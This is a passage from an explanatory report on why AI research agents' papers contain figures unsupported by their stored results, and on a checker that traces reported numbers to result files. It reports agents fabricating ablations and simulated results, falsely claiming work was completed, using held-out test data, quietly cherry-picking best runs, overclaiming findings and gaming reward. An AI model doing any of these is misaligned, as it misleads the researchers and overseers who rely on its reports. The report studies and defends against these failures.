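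Claude Opus 5.5 is among the seven, at 14%, even though the judge rated it nearly as highly as Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked at a few headline numbers, which this agent reported correctly, and that many of its other numbers are no easier to trace than those of weaker agents. They read 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable after all, while others had been calculated during writing and never saved.

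Recently released agents can still be unreliable. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were among the leading models in August 2026, and all 45 of their papers failed. By contrast, FARS had discrepancies in only 0.4% of its claims, though these affected three of its 30 papers.

Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers. The recorded faults include falsely claiming that work was completed and using held-out test data during development. Comparing a paper's numbers with the result files would not necessarily reveal either fault. Fifteen papers are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If they were independent draws, four failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

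## Why model summaries drift from stored results

Most of the unsupported figures in the hand-labelled sample had a match in the agent's files, which suggests many errors arise after the experiments, as results are carried from the files into the paper. The table lists seven possible causes and grades the evidence for each. "Traced" means researchers followed particular wrong statements back to the step that produced them. "Measured" means they quantified how much information a step loses. "Plausible" means the cause would explain known errors, but researchers have not tied any particular error to it.

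| Cause | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The writing model sees summaries, not result files | A real score ends up attached to the wrong run | Traced |
| Coding and writing share no record | The paper describes a method that the code does not implement | Traced |
| Software shortens a long session into notes | Values, labels and rules disappear | Loss measured, effect on papers plausible |
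| A rerun replaces a result after drafting | The old figure stays in the text | Plausible |
| An experiment failed or never ran | The writing model invents what is missing | Traced |
| The model calculates while writing | The figure has no stored source, and the arithmetic may be wrong | Unsaved values found, error rate unknown |
| The model favours a successful story | Weak or failed results read as strong ones | Seen in cases, general tendency plausible |

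### Writing from summaries

In the clearest traced case, an AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79. The higher score came from an ablation in which the agent had removed the solution's special starting step.

Meng and colleagues re-evaluated the solutions behind 12 of the system's papers and found that seven reported a different score. They traced four of the seven to this kind of mix-up between stages. Besides the 25.39, one paper's score was 56% too high, another's was 17% too high and a third's was 4.7% too low.

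Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking because they believe the writing model chose the most favourable score available. However, one score was too low on a task where higher is better, which does not fit that explanation. Confusion between the summaries of the system's four stages could explain all four errors, though a bias towards good results may have influenced which wrong score the model picked.

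Two of the other three mismatches occurred because the solution tuned its own parameters only under a certain system setting, which was different when Meng and colleagues reran the code. In the third, the paper gave a cost in dollars, but the evaluator calculates a combined score.

Summaries can also hide a failed experiment. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea from proposal to finished paper. Claude Code ran the experiments, and an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated the output. One report described the hypothesis as validated, although the experiment had produced only a dummy reward signal and the baseline had reached less than a tenth of its published score. Trehan and Chopra traced such false successes to evaluations that relied on report files from the experiment stage instead of the raw logs.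 Their evidence is qualitative, and four attempts are too few to show how common the problem is.

Copying also seems to have caused errors in Jr. AI Scientist, a system that extends an existing paper. Its developers added code that converts the ablation results into finished tables, so the writing agent no longer has to retype them. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* states that this significantly reduced transcription errors but gives no counts.

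### Coding and writing as separate phases

AutoResearchClaw, another system in the audit by Meng and colleagues, runs 23 stages in a fixed order. It generates code in stages 10 to 13 and writes the paper in stages 16 to 23, with no shared description of the method. The writing agent receives data about the experiments but not the logic of the solution, so it invents names for algorithms and guesses how they work. In one case, the text described a beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions at each step, while the code used a simple greedy rule.

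Only 3 of the system's 15 method sections matched the code. When a method section doesn't match, the paper's score may still be correct, but readers will credit it to an algorithm that never ran.

The split between phases does not explain AutoResearchClaw's wrong scores. Seven of its 12 testable papers failed the comparison of scores, and Meng and colleagues found three reasons:

- Some solutions crashed in the new evaluation because they depended on helper files missing from the submitted code.
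- On one task, the system had used an altered copy of the evaluator.
- On another, scores vary by 2–3% from run to run.

Mismatches also occur when a single agent does both jobs, as in DeepScientist, where most method sections did not match the code. Giving the writing agent the code only partly solves the problem. Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent reads the final code, yet one of its papers described a processing step that the code includes as an option but never uses. The developers blame the many edits the coding agent makes while trying to improve its results, which make the code harder to follow.

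### Shortening a long session into notes

When the record of an agent's session outgrows the context window, the software replaces it with a shorter version, a process called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer sees whatever the shorter version leaves out. The agent can recover that information only by finding it again, for instance in a file.

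Experimental results are especially vulnerable to errors when an agent's context is shortened. In real sessions with agents such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool output takes up the largest share of the context, according to *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). This output mixes prose, which can be shortened heavily, with exact values such as file paths and checksums, where one changed character can make a later step fail. An accuracy such as 0.8203 is also an exact value, but a wrong digit in it causes no error message.

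Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 thousands of numerical facts about how strongly particular drugs act on particular targets. As long as the facts fitted in the context window, the model answered every question correctly, even with 7,000 of them. The researchers then had Claude summarise 2,000 facts in about 3,000 characters, 37 times shorter than the original. Working from the summary, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly. For the other 60%, it replied that it did not have the information, and it made up no answers.

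Such a summary has room for only one and a half characters per fact, so heavy losses were inevitable. Zahn and Chana also propose a rival way to store facts, which gives them an interest in showing that summaries fail. Still, the model reported what it had lost. In this test, compaction omitted figures but did not alter them. A wrong figure in a paper would then need a second step, such as a writing model filling in a missing figure to complete a table.

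The details a summary keeps also depend on the agent's task when it writes the summary. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, reduced short texts to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences that a model judged necessary for one question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 percentage points higher than after random deletion. Accuracy on later questions about the same text was no higher than after random deletion, and it was 2.9 points lower when the later answer was in different sentences from the first.

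An agent that compacts its context while fixing a bug might keep the error message and drop the seed numbers it will need for the paper. But choosing sentences for the current question can still work better than deleting at random, as Yao and colleagues found using recorded agent sessions where later steps needed exact identifiers.

Studies of whole tasks disagree about how much harm compaction does. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a language model cut an agent's context to 10% partway through tasks the agent had reliably solved before. The agent then completed between 46.0% and 68.5% of them, depending on which model shortened the context.

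*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports much less damage. For two models with million-token context windows, scores were nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. But in the same study, about one of three task rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. Zahn and Chana saw a similar decline in a simulated conversation with 20 project rules, where 91% remained after one round of compaction and 46% after three.

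These results are compatible if benchmark scores seldom depend on the details that compaction removes, though a research paper does depend on them. An agent that has lost the rule "report the mean of all seeds" can still finish the paper, but it may report the result from the best seed without noticing.

Sometimes a summary reports a figure correctly but omits its context. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) found that fluent, factually plausible summaries of company disclosures could still change later investment decisions because they left out caveats, offsetting facts or comparisons. One DeepScientist paper contains an error of this type, although the cause is unknown. It stated that higher scores were better on a task where the score is a cost, so the baseline's 1035.1, the worst result, looked like the best.

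None of these studies followed a figure from a compacted session into a research paper. Trehan and Chopra come closest, having observed a research agent at work. As sessions grew longer, their coding agent made up training settings instead of looking them up in the plan. It also misremembered functions it had written earlier, which led to mismatched metric calculations. These observations are consistent with the measured losses, but they do not show how many errors in AI-written papers come from compaction.

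### Figures left over from earlier runs

If an agent drafts its results section, then finds a bug and repeats the experiment, every number in the draft is out of date until it is updated. Agents in *Into the Unknown* had many chances to leave old numbers in place, because the benchmark's developers relaunched them for up to five rounds on the same paper.

However, direct evidence is missing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples of six patterns among the misattributed figures. None is clearly a superseded result, but their labels did not distinguish such figures from the others.

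This cause could explain some errors in experiment descriptions, such as a paper's figure of 400 training epochs when its logs show 320. The 400 could come from a plan that the agent later cut short, or it could equally be a careless slip.

A system that starts writing only after its experiments have ended, as Jr. AI Scientist does, avoids an outdated draft but can still take results from an outdated file. Jr. AI Scientist allows up to 50 rounds of improvement and puts the improved code in a new file to avoid overwriting the first version's results, so the older results remain available to copy.

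### Filling a gap

Jr. AI Scientist's developers checked three of the system's papers against the code and results. At least two described additional experiments that the system had never run, even though the writing agent was explicitly told not to include nonexistent results. The developers warn that even human reviewers could miss these fabrications because they were in ablations and side analyses, whereas a made-up main result would be easier to notice.

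During development, when an AI reviewer commented that a draft lacked thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often invented ablations and added them to the draft, and the review score went up. The reviewer read only the paper, so it could not tell real ablations from invented ones.

The developers told the writing agent not to invent data when feedback called for an experiment it could not do. They also gave it better-structured results, with a detailed description of each setting and outcome. This second measure was particularly important, because the agent still tended to make up results when it lacked enough correct information, despite the ban. This suggests that a lack of information contributes more to the problem than a lack of instructions, though the developers did not run a controlled comparison and report no rates.

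Choosing papers by their review scores can make the problem worse. Among several papers that Jr. AI Scientist wrote from the same starting point, the developers selected one that an AI reviewer had given a 6. Others had received 6.25 and 6.50 but, on inspection, contained more invented numbers and claims.

An agent can also fill a gap by running an easier experiment. In one of Trehan and Chopra's attempts, training had reached only 1% of the planned steps when it ran into time and usage limits. The coding agent then replaced the planning method central to the research idea with a simpler standard one. A writing model that worked from the original plan would describe the intended method but report the simpler one's score. *MLR-Bench* recorded a more serious case, in which an agent generated simulated results after its code failed.

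### Arithmetic in the text

Models also calculate figures as they write. In the invented experiment, a corrected draft might state that the method "reduces errors by 3.4%". The error rate fell from 19.24% to 18.59%, so the calculation is right, but no file contains 3.4. If the model had used the misattributed accuracies of 82.0% and 80.5%, the result would have been 7.7%. Readers can't tell from the sentence alone which accuracies the model used.

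Alfaqeeh and colleagues found unsaved values of this kind in papers by Claude Opus 5.5. They also report that the average share of numbers that match nothing in the result files ranges from 0.8% for the two OpenAI agents to 6.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Those shares are a poor estimate of how often models calculate values without saving them. Some of the unmatched figures are quoted from earlier publications, which would make the shares too high. But many unsaved values will match an unrelated entry by chance, as 88% of the deliberately altered figures did, which would make the shares too low. It is also unclear how often the calculations themselves are wrong.

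### A preference for good news

Trehan and Chopra found that their agents consistently overstated their work. When writing a paper, Claude Code would call it the first ever in its field or claim "seminal contributions", whatever the results were. The developers of Jr. AI Scientist also found that when the new method did better in a table, the writing agent added plausible but unfounded explanations. It also read more into figures than they showed.

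Trehan and Chopra suggest that model summaries drift from stored results because training on human feedback rewards models for agreeable and helpful answers. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

The available measurements cover related behaviour. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. That comparison covers the model's general behaviour and doesn't include a rate for exaggerated research results.

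The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Overclaiming may vary just as much between models, but these rates don't measure it, because a model could game a test and honestly report doing so, or do the work properly and exaggerate the result.

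InnovationEval, a test of whether agents can do AI research, illustrates how a preference for good results can inflate a reported gain. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, with little or no disclosure. After the evaluators removed the selection that broke the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained.

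### Do longer runs cause more errors?

If agents lose information as they work, longer runs should produce less reliable papers. This seems to be the case in *Into the Unknown*, where papers from longer runs tended to pass a smaller share of the integrity criteria (rank correlation −0.37).

That link disappears in the regression by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who fitted this equation to all 135 papers:

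share of criteria passed = β₀ + β₁ × log(hours) + agent effect + task effect + error

The agent effect is a constant for each agent, and the task effect is a constant for each problem. With both included, β₁ measures whether an agent's papers get worse when its runs are longer than expected for that agent and task.

| Included in the equation | β₁ (standard error) | p-value | Variation explained |
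|---|---|---|---|
| Run length only | −5.21 (1.28) | below 0.001 | 11% |
| Run length and agent | −0.33 (0.99) | 0.74 | 61% |
| Run length, agent and task | −0.61 (1.12) | 0.59 | 77% |

When run length is the only predictor, each doubling of it is associated with a drop of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of criteria passed, assuming natural logarithms. When agent and task are included, the drop shrinks to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the standard error, the plausible range runs from a drop of about 1.9 points to a rise of 1.1, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

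This is good evidence against the idea that agents become unreliable simply because they run for a long time, but it is weaker evidence about compaction. The equation uses clock time, and an agent may spend hours waiting for a model to train while adding little text to its context. If one agent's software compacts badly on every task, the agent effect would also include the resulting loss of reliability. Counting how often the software compacted each session would test the effect of compaction more directly.

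### Why telling the model to be careful is not enough

A careful second reading can catch an arithmetic slip or a contradiction, but it cannot recover information that the model no longer has. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this formally by noting that two different session histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same shortened version, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂).

In the invented experiment, suppose 0.8203 is the mean of three seeds in one history and the result of seed 2 alone in another. If both histories are shortened to the note "accuracy 0.8203", a model given only that note cannot determine whether the number is the mean or the single-seed result, however the prompt is worded.

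Checking the draft against the summary has the same weakness. The 25.39 was in a summary that the writing model received, so a search of the summaries would have found a match. A different model may check no better if it reads the same text. In Trehan and Chopra's system, a Gemini model evaluated experiments that Claude had run, but false successes got through when the evaluation relied on the report files.

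Jr. AI Scientist shows that repeated self-checking may achieve little. Its writing agent checks whether the draft's text agrees with the results, revises the draft, and goes through this cycle three times. The finished papers still described experiments that were never run. The cycle also includes an AI review, which led the agent to invent ablations during development, so another round of revision can add false claims as well as remove them.

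Keeping the original files helps only if the agent opens them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the full context to disk before each compaction brought no consistent improvement over an ordinary summary. Trehan and Chopra gave their coding agent a configuration file and clear instructions to consult it, but the agent did not reliably follow them.

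## Tracing a reported number to the result it describes

A program that checks a paper against its files needs a rule for deciding when a stored value supports a number in the text. The obvious rule is value matching, which accepts a reported number if any value in the outputs rounds to it. Value matching accepts the 82.0% in the invented draft because the result file for seed 2 contains 0.8203.

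### Why finding the value proves little

In a large folder, almost any number will match something. Suppose an agent's files hold 2,000 values scattered at random between 0 and 1. A figure with three decimals, such as 0.820, matches any stored value within 0.0005 of it, which is a window 0.001 wide. On average, two of the 2,000 values fall in a window of that width. The probability that at least one does is approximately

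P = 1 − e^(−N × w)

where N is the number of stored values and w is the width of the window. Here N × w is 2, so P is 86%. A fourth decimal narrows the window to 0.0001 and cuts the probability to 18%, but with 20,000 stored values it is back at 86%. A percentage with one decimal, such as 82.0%, counts as a three-decimal figure.

Chance matches are even more likely in real results, because the values cluster. If half of the 2,000 values were accuracies between 0.7 and 0.9, a made-up accuracy in that range would match one of them more than 99% of the time.

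The measured rate is similar, since 88% of the figures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately altered still matched a stored entry. Value matching did no better on the figures that annotators had labelled by hand. Of the 211 that were not settings or extraction errors, 158 were traceable and 53 were not. Value matching accepted all 158 traceable figures and 50 of the 53 untraceable ones. Because it rejected only three figures, at least three of the six with no source in the files must have matched an entry anyway.

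Narrowing the search to the relevant condition removes some of these false matches. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that holds the mean, the standard deviation and the single-seed values for each experimental condition. After a model drafts the paper, a program compares every number with the registry entries for the relevant condition. The system rejects the document if a number in the abstract or results has no match, and it replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder. This should stop a baseline's score from being reported as the new method's. But the check, as described, would probably accept both figures in the invented draft, because each is a single-seed value for the right condition.

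The same weakness appears outside research papers. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked each number's value and meaning separately. The value check tests whether the digits match the cited document, and the binding check tests whether the number belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope the agent gave for it. When asked how many Take-Two Interactive shares the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. A filing contains that number, but it is the holding of one member firm, while the group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

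Between 95% and 99% of each agent's numbers passed the value check. Of the claims that failed any check, 68–82% had the right digits but the wrong meaning, or 54–72% if we exclude cases where an agent did correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. On questions about group holdings, which covered only nine groups, about 91% of the numbers passed the value check and fewer than half passed the binding check. These rates are weak evidence about research agents, which report their own experiments, but they show that nearly all numbers can pass a value check while many answers are wrong.

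### How the checker links a number to a result

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues released in October 2026 compares the words around a reported number with the labels on the stored value. It has six steps and is deterministic, so the same files always get the same verdict.

The program first extracts the numbers from the paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it. It fills in any numbers that the agent inserted through macros and removes the bibliography. As context, it keeps the surrounding 160 characters for each number in a sentence, and the row label, column header and caption for each number in a table.

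**2. The program indexes the results.** It collects every number from the machine-written result files, along with words that describe it. In a JSON file, these words come from the path of keys leading to the value, such as "method", "seed2" and "accuracy". In a table file, they come from the column header and the first fields of the row, and in a log, they come from the line itself. The program also uses the words in the file's path. It sets aside bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers and tables of more than 200 rows, because a paper's summary figures rarely come from such data.

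**3. Find matching values.** Let v be the reported value, d the number of decimals it has, and u a stored value. The two match if

|u − v| ≤ 0.5 × 10^(−d)

apart from a tiny allowance for computer rounding error. If the paper gives a percentage, the program also tries 100 × u. For 82.0%, v is 82.0 and d is 1, so the tolerance is 0.05. The stored 0.8203 becomes 82.03, which is only 0.03 away, and it matches.

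**4. Score the context.** Let C be the set of content words around the reported figure and E the set of words attached to the stored value. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets together, and |C| is the number of words around the figure. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Dividing by the combined number of words lowers the score of long, general labels, which would otherwise overlap with almost any sentence. If several stored values match, the claim's score, S, is the highest of theirs. If none match, S is 0.

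**5. Compare with decoys.** A decoy is a copy of the claim with the same words and a slightly different value. The program normally makes ten, by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. For 82.0% they are 81.0, 81.2, 81.4, 81.6, 81.8, 82.2, 82.4, 82.6, 82.8 and 83.0. It scores each decoy like the original claim and calculates

p = (1 + D) / (1 + K)

where K is the number of decoys and D is the number that score at least as high as the reported value. If the reported value beats all ten, p is 1/11, or 0.09. This calibration p-value ranks the reported value among its neighbours. It is not the probability that the claim is false.

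**6. Give a verdict.** The program has three:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certified | S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1 |
| Unattributed | A stored value matches, but S is too low or p is too high |
| Untraced | No stored value matches, apart from bulk data |

With ten decoys, p is below 0.1 only if no decoy matches or beats the reported value. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed both thresholds before anyone labelled a figure, so they could not have fitted them to the labels.

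In one of the benchmark papers, the agent wrote that an entropy "rises ... to 0.8749 bits". Two stored values matched this figure. The better match, 0.87487, was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the figure. For the encoder result of 0.1000, the closest match was a configuration value. It scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the result unattributed. The annotators agreed with both verdicts.

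### The 82.0% under the checker

In the invented experiment, suppose the words around 82.0% are {method, mean, accuracy, three, seeds} and a script saved the two means alongside the six single-seed results.

Only the stored value for seed 2 matches 82.0%, and its words are {method, seed2, accuracy}. It shares two words with the claim, and the two sets contain six distinct words in total. Its score is 2 / (√6 × √5), or 0.37, well above the threshold of 0.12. If the checker used only the score, it would certify the false claim.

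The decoy 81.4 matches the stored mean of 0.8141, whose words are {method, mean, accuracy}. All three occur in the claim, so the decoy scores 3 / (√5 × √5), or 0.60. The other nine decoys match nothing. Because one decoy scores higher than the reported value, p is 2/11, or 0.18, and the checker leaves the claim unattributed.

But if no script had saved the mean, no decoy would match anything, so p would be 1/11 and the checker would certify the false claim. It would also mark the correct mean of 81.4% as "untraced", because no file would contain it.

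| Figure in the paper | Mean saved | Mean not saved |
|---|---|---|
| 82.0% (wrong) | Unattributed | Certified |
| 81.4% (right) | Certified | Untraced |

Even when the mean is saved, the checker catches a misattributed figure only if the correct value happens to match one of the ten nearby decoys. The mean here was 0.8141, which rounds to 81.4%, one of the decoys for 82.0%. If it had been 0.8151, it would have rounded to 81.5%, which the decoys skip, and the checker would have certified 82.0% even though the true mean was saved in the same folder.

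The underlying problem is that the checker starts from the reported value and tests whether the words fit, rather than finding the result that best fits the words and then comparing the values. *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, a tool that relies more on the words. It checks newspaper articles and other summaries against a database. It uses the words in and around a sentence to assemble thousands of candidate queries, then runs them and compares the rounded results with the number in the text. For the invented draft, "mean", "accuracy" and "method" would suggest a query for the method's average accuracy, which would return 0.8141 even if nobody had saved that average.

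AggChecker also uses the reported value. Because most claims are accurate, it treats a query whose result matches the reported number as more likely to be the one the writer meant. This rule would favor a query for the method's highest accuracy, which returns 0.8203, so the tool could still accept 82.0%. AggChecker found errors in about a third of 53 articles and other texts, which contained 392 claims in total. It requires data in database tables with named columns, which a folder of logs and nested result files does not provide.

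### How far to trust a certification

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with the hand labels on the 211 claims. The checker certified 85 figures, of which the annotators had labelled 78 traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84–97%). On the held-out papers, which the team drew after freezing the rules, 27 of 29 certified figures were traceable.

The checker's recall is much lower than its precision. Recall, the share of traceable figures that it certifies, was 34% on the held-out papers, after weighting to correct for the oversampling of certified figures. Its coverage, the share of all claims that it certifies, was 23%, so it leaves most of a typical paper's numbers unverified.

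Looser settings resolve more cases, but less precisely. Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose two variants before drawing the held-out sample. Both dropped the minimum score, and one also allowed a higher p. The variants had recall of 51% and 55% and precision of 88% and 89%, compared with 95% precision for the strict setting, weighted the same way.

The team tested several combinations of the checker's rules to find out which parts of the checker matter. The last column shows how often each combination accepted figures deliberately shifted by seven units, a shift the checker never uses for its own decoys.

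| Rule | Accepted | Traceable | Precision | Recall, unweighted | Wrong values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 | 76% | 100% | 87.4% |
| The value occurs outside bulk data | 206 | 158 | 77% | 100% | 71.7% |
| Context score only | 103 | 95 | 92% | 60% | 18.9% |
| Decoy test only | 120 | 104 | 87% | 66% | 3.8% |
| Context score and decoy test | 85 | 78 | 92% | 49% | 1.3% |

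Most of the protection against misattribution comes from the context score, which on its own cut the number of unsupported figures accepted from 48 to eight. Adding the decoy test reduced that to seven but also rejected 17 traceable figures. This small benefit is consistent with the invented example, where a decoy caught the wrong figure only because of where the mean happened to lie.

The decoy test reduced the acceptance of deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%, so it should help when an agent invents a number that happens to match a stored value with a plausible label. Such cases are rare in the hand-labelled sample. Someone who expects only mislabelled results could omit the test and certify more figures. Alfaqeeh and colleagues keep it because they do not want a checker to certify values that no experiment produced.

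Neither test explains the seven wrong certifications, which the study does not describe individually. A wrong certification could result from a missing mean, as in the table for 82.0%, or from a label that fits two results equally well.

### Why a more sophisticated comparison did worse

Counting shared words is crude because it treats "error" and "loss" as different words, even though they can mean nearly the same thing in a machine-learning paper. Sentence embeddings seem a natural improvement. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

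Alfaqeeh and colleagues replaced the word-overlap score with embedding similarity and compared the two versions on 129 claims not used for tuning. They set the embedding version's threshold to match the original's precision on the tuning data. Without decoys, the embedding version certified 21 figures, 20 of which were traceable. The original certified 57, of which 51 were traceable. With the decoy test, the embedding version certified 54, but only 40 were traceable, so its precision fell to 74%.

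The team's explanation is that the labels in result files are not ordinary language. For example, "rel_l2_std" means the standard deviation of a relative error, and only its last three letters distinguish it from the mean. An embedding model places texts on the same subject close together, so it is poorly suited to detecting when a paper has reported the standard deviation as the error itself.

Embeddings also capture numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used embedding models on financial text and found that they generally had trouble representing numerical details, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. This can't be the main problem here, because the checker still compares reported and stored values by its rounding rule. But it could add to the errors where a number is part of a label, as in "seed 2" and "seed 3".

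The comparison covers one small, general-purpose embedding model. A model trained on code or result files might do better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the same evidence to a language model. The language model recognised far more of the traceable figures but also accepted more of the misattributed ones.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the 211 hand-labelled claims, but the annotators had labelled 80 of those 126 as traceable. Someone who treated every uncertified claim as wrong would have wrongly rejected 80 traceable claims while catching 46 unsupported ones.

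A refusal to certify carries some information, but not much. On the held-out papers, after weighting, roughly 66% of all the claims were traceable, as the study's rates for precision and coverage imply. Among uncertified claims the share was 57%. Put another way, an unsupported figure was about one and a half times as likely as a traceable one to go uncertified. A certification is far more informative, since a traceable figure was about ten times as likely to receive one. (The tenfold estimate is rough, because it depends on only two wrong certifications.)

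Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable figures that the checker had missed in the data they used for tuning:

| Why the checker missed the figure | Figures |
|---|---|
| Another stored value matched and scored higher than the right one | 18 |
| The right value beat every decoy, but its score was below 0.12 | 13 |
| The right value scored well, but a decoy scored at least as high | 6 |

The low scores mostly come from sentences that report several results at once, because each additional result adds words that lower the score of the others. If a stored value has three words attached to it and all three occur around the reported figure, the score is 3 divided by the number of different words in the passage. It drops below 0.12 once the passage has more than 25 different words. If only two of the three occur there, 17 are enough. A sentence that reports several results can easily be that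 long.

Ties with decoys are common where a paper compares similar experiments. In the invented example, the full sentence also mentions the baseline, and including that word would bring the claim to six words. The method's mean and the baseline's mean would then both score 3 / (√6 × √6), or 0.50. The baseline's 80.8% is one of the decoys for 81.4%, and a tie counts against the claim, so the checker would leave the correct figure unattributed.

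In the largest group, the checker found the right value but chose a different entry, usually a log line or a value with a generic label. The team tried two other ways of scoring the overlap, and neither was better.

"Untraced" is a stronger warning than "unattributed". Five of the hand-labelled claims matched nothing outside bulk data, and none of them was traceable. But a correct mean would also be labelled "untraced" if no script had saved it.

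A checker can also have bugs. When Zhu and colleagues first ran their scorer on answers from Claude Opus 5.5, 70.8% of the numbers passed the binding check. A review of a sample of the failures found 18 kinds of scoring error, such as mishandling dates written in an unexpected form. After the team fixed these errors, 93.8% of the numbers in the same answers passed, so most of the original failures were the scorer's mistakes. A financial analyst's review found that about 20% of the binding failures reported by the corrected scorer were still wrong.

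For these reasons, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified figures to a person instead of rejecting them. To help the reviewer, the program lists the best-matching entries for each figure. For 82.0%, a reviewer would see the label "seed2" next to the word "mean" and could identify the mistake in seconds.

The agent could also record the source of each number as it writes, so that nobody has to infer it afterwards. In Meng and colleagues' system, the writing model first produces notes that tag every factual claim with its source, such as a log line number or an entry in a score file. Code then checks whether the tagged file exists and whether the reported score matches the one from the best run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a broader record, a log that a system can add to but never rewrite. The log links each evaluation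 result to a specific program, table or other artefact, and keeps every event that revises a claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that this proposal outlines but does not implement a checker for a paper's numbers. Their own checker works on the files that agents already leave behind.

### What the spread between agents measures

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the strict checker on all 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown*. It produced results for 99, which contained 14,577 figures. Of the rest, three had no figures to check, 15 timed out because their result files were very large, two failed, and 16 were too large for the team's storage. The results therefore leave out the biggest submissions.

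| Agent | Submissions checked | Certified | Value found but not certified | Value not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 75.6% | 23.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 62.8% | 36.4% | 0.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17.3% | 76.6% | 6.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 16.7% | 78.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 13.8% | 85.2% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11.5% | 84.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 8.6% | 84.8% | 6.6% |
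| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8.2% | 87.5% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 7.8% | 89.0% | 3.2% |

The percentages are averages over each agent's submissions. Value matching would make all nine agents look excellent, since at least 93% of each agent's numbers appear somewhere in its files.

The checker certified a different share of the numbers in the two OpenAI agents' papers than in the other agents' papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the numbers are, rather than to how easily the checker can read each agent's files. As evidence, they report that the checker certified 50% of the figures hand-labelled as traceable in Sol's papers and 49% of those in the other agents' papers.

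That comparison cannot support the conclusion. For every agent, the annotators' sample from each submission drew about 40% of its numbers from those the checker had already certified. This quota makes the certified share of the sample more similar across agents, so similar recall in the sample is weak evidence that recall is similar in the full papers.

The checker's recall seems to differ between agents. If it recognised only about a third of the sound figures in every agent's papers, it would certify about a third of the figures in a flawless paper, but it certified 63% of Sol's figures and 76% of Astra's. It must therefore recognise a much larger share of the sound figures in those papers, perhaps because the two agents label their results more clearly or write sentences with fewer numbers.

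The gap probably reflects both better reporting and files that are easier to search, and the current data cannot separate the two. Across the 99 submissions, the language-model judge's integrity scores correlated only weakly with the certified share (0.22). A fairer comparison would need a random sample of figures from each agent's papers, labelled without regard to what the checker had certified.

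## Testing averages, comparisons and conclusions

Many statements in a research paper match no stored value because the writer calculated them. The tracing program by Alfaqeeh and colleagues cannot confirm a correct mean if no script saved it, and it skips claims without numbers, such as "better on every seed". Checking these claims requires repeating the calculation. Psychology researchers were already doing this a decade ago, using only the numbers in published papers.

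### Checks that need only the paper

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to find arithmetically impossible averages. Suppose 25 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper gives the mean as 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, so the possible means are 1/25, or 0.04, apart. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers can average 3.47.

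If N people answer L questions each and the paper averages all their answers, the possible means are 1/(N × L) apart. The test works only when N × L is less than 10^D, where D is the number of decimals in the reported mean. For one question and two decimals, that means fewer than 100 people. Close to the limit, the test misses most errors. With 75 people, for example, a randomly mistyped mean has a 75% chance of still being a possible value.

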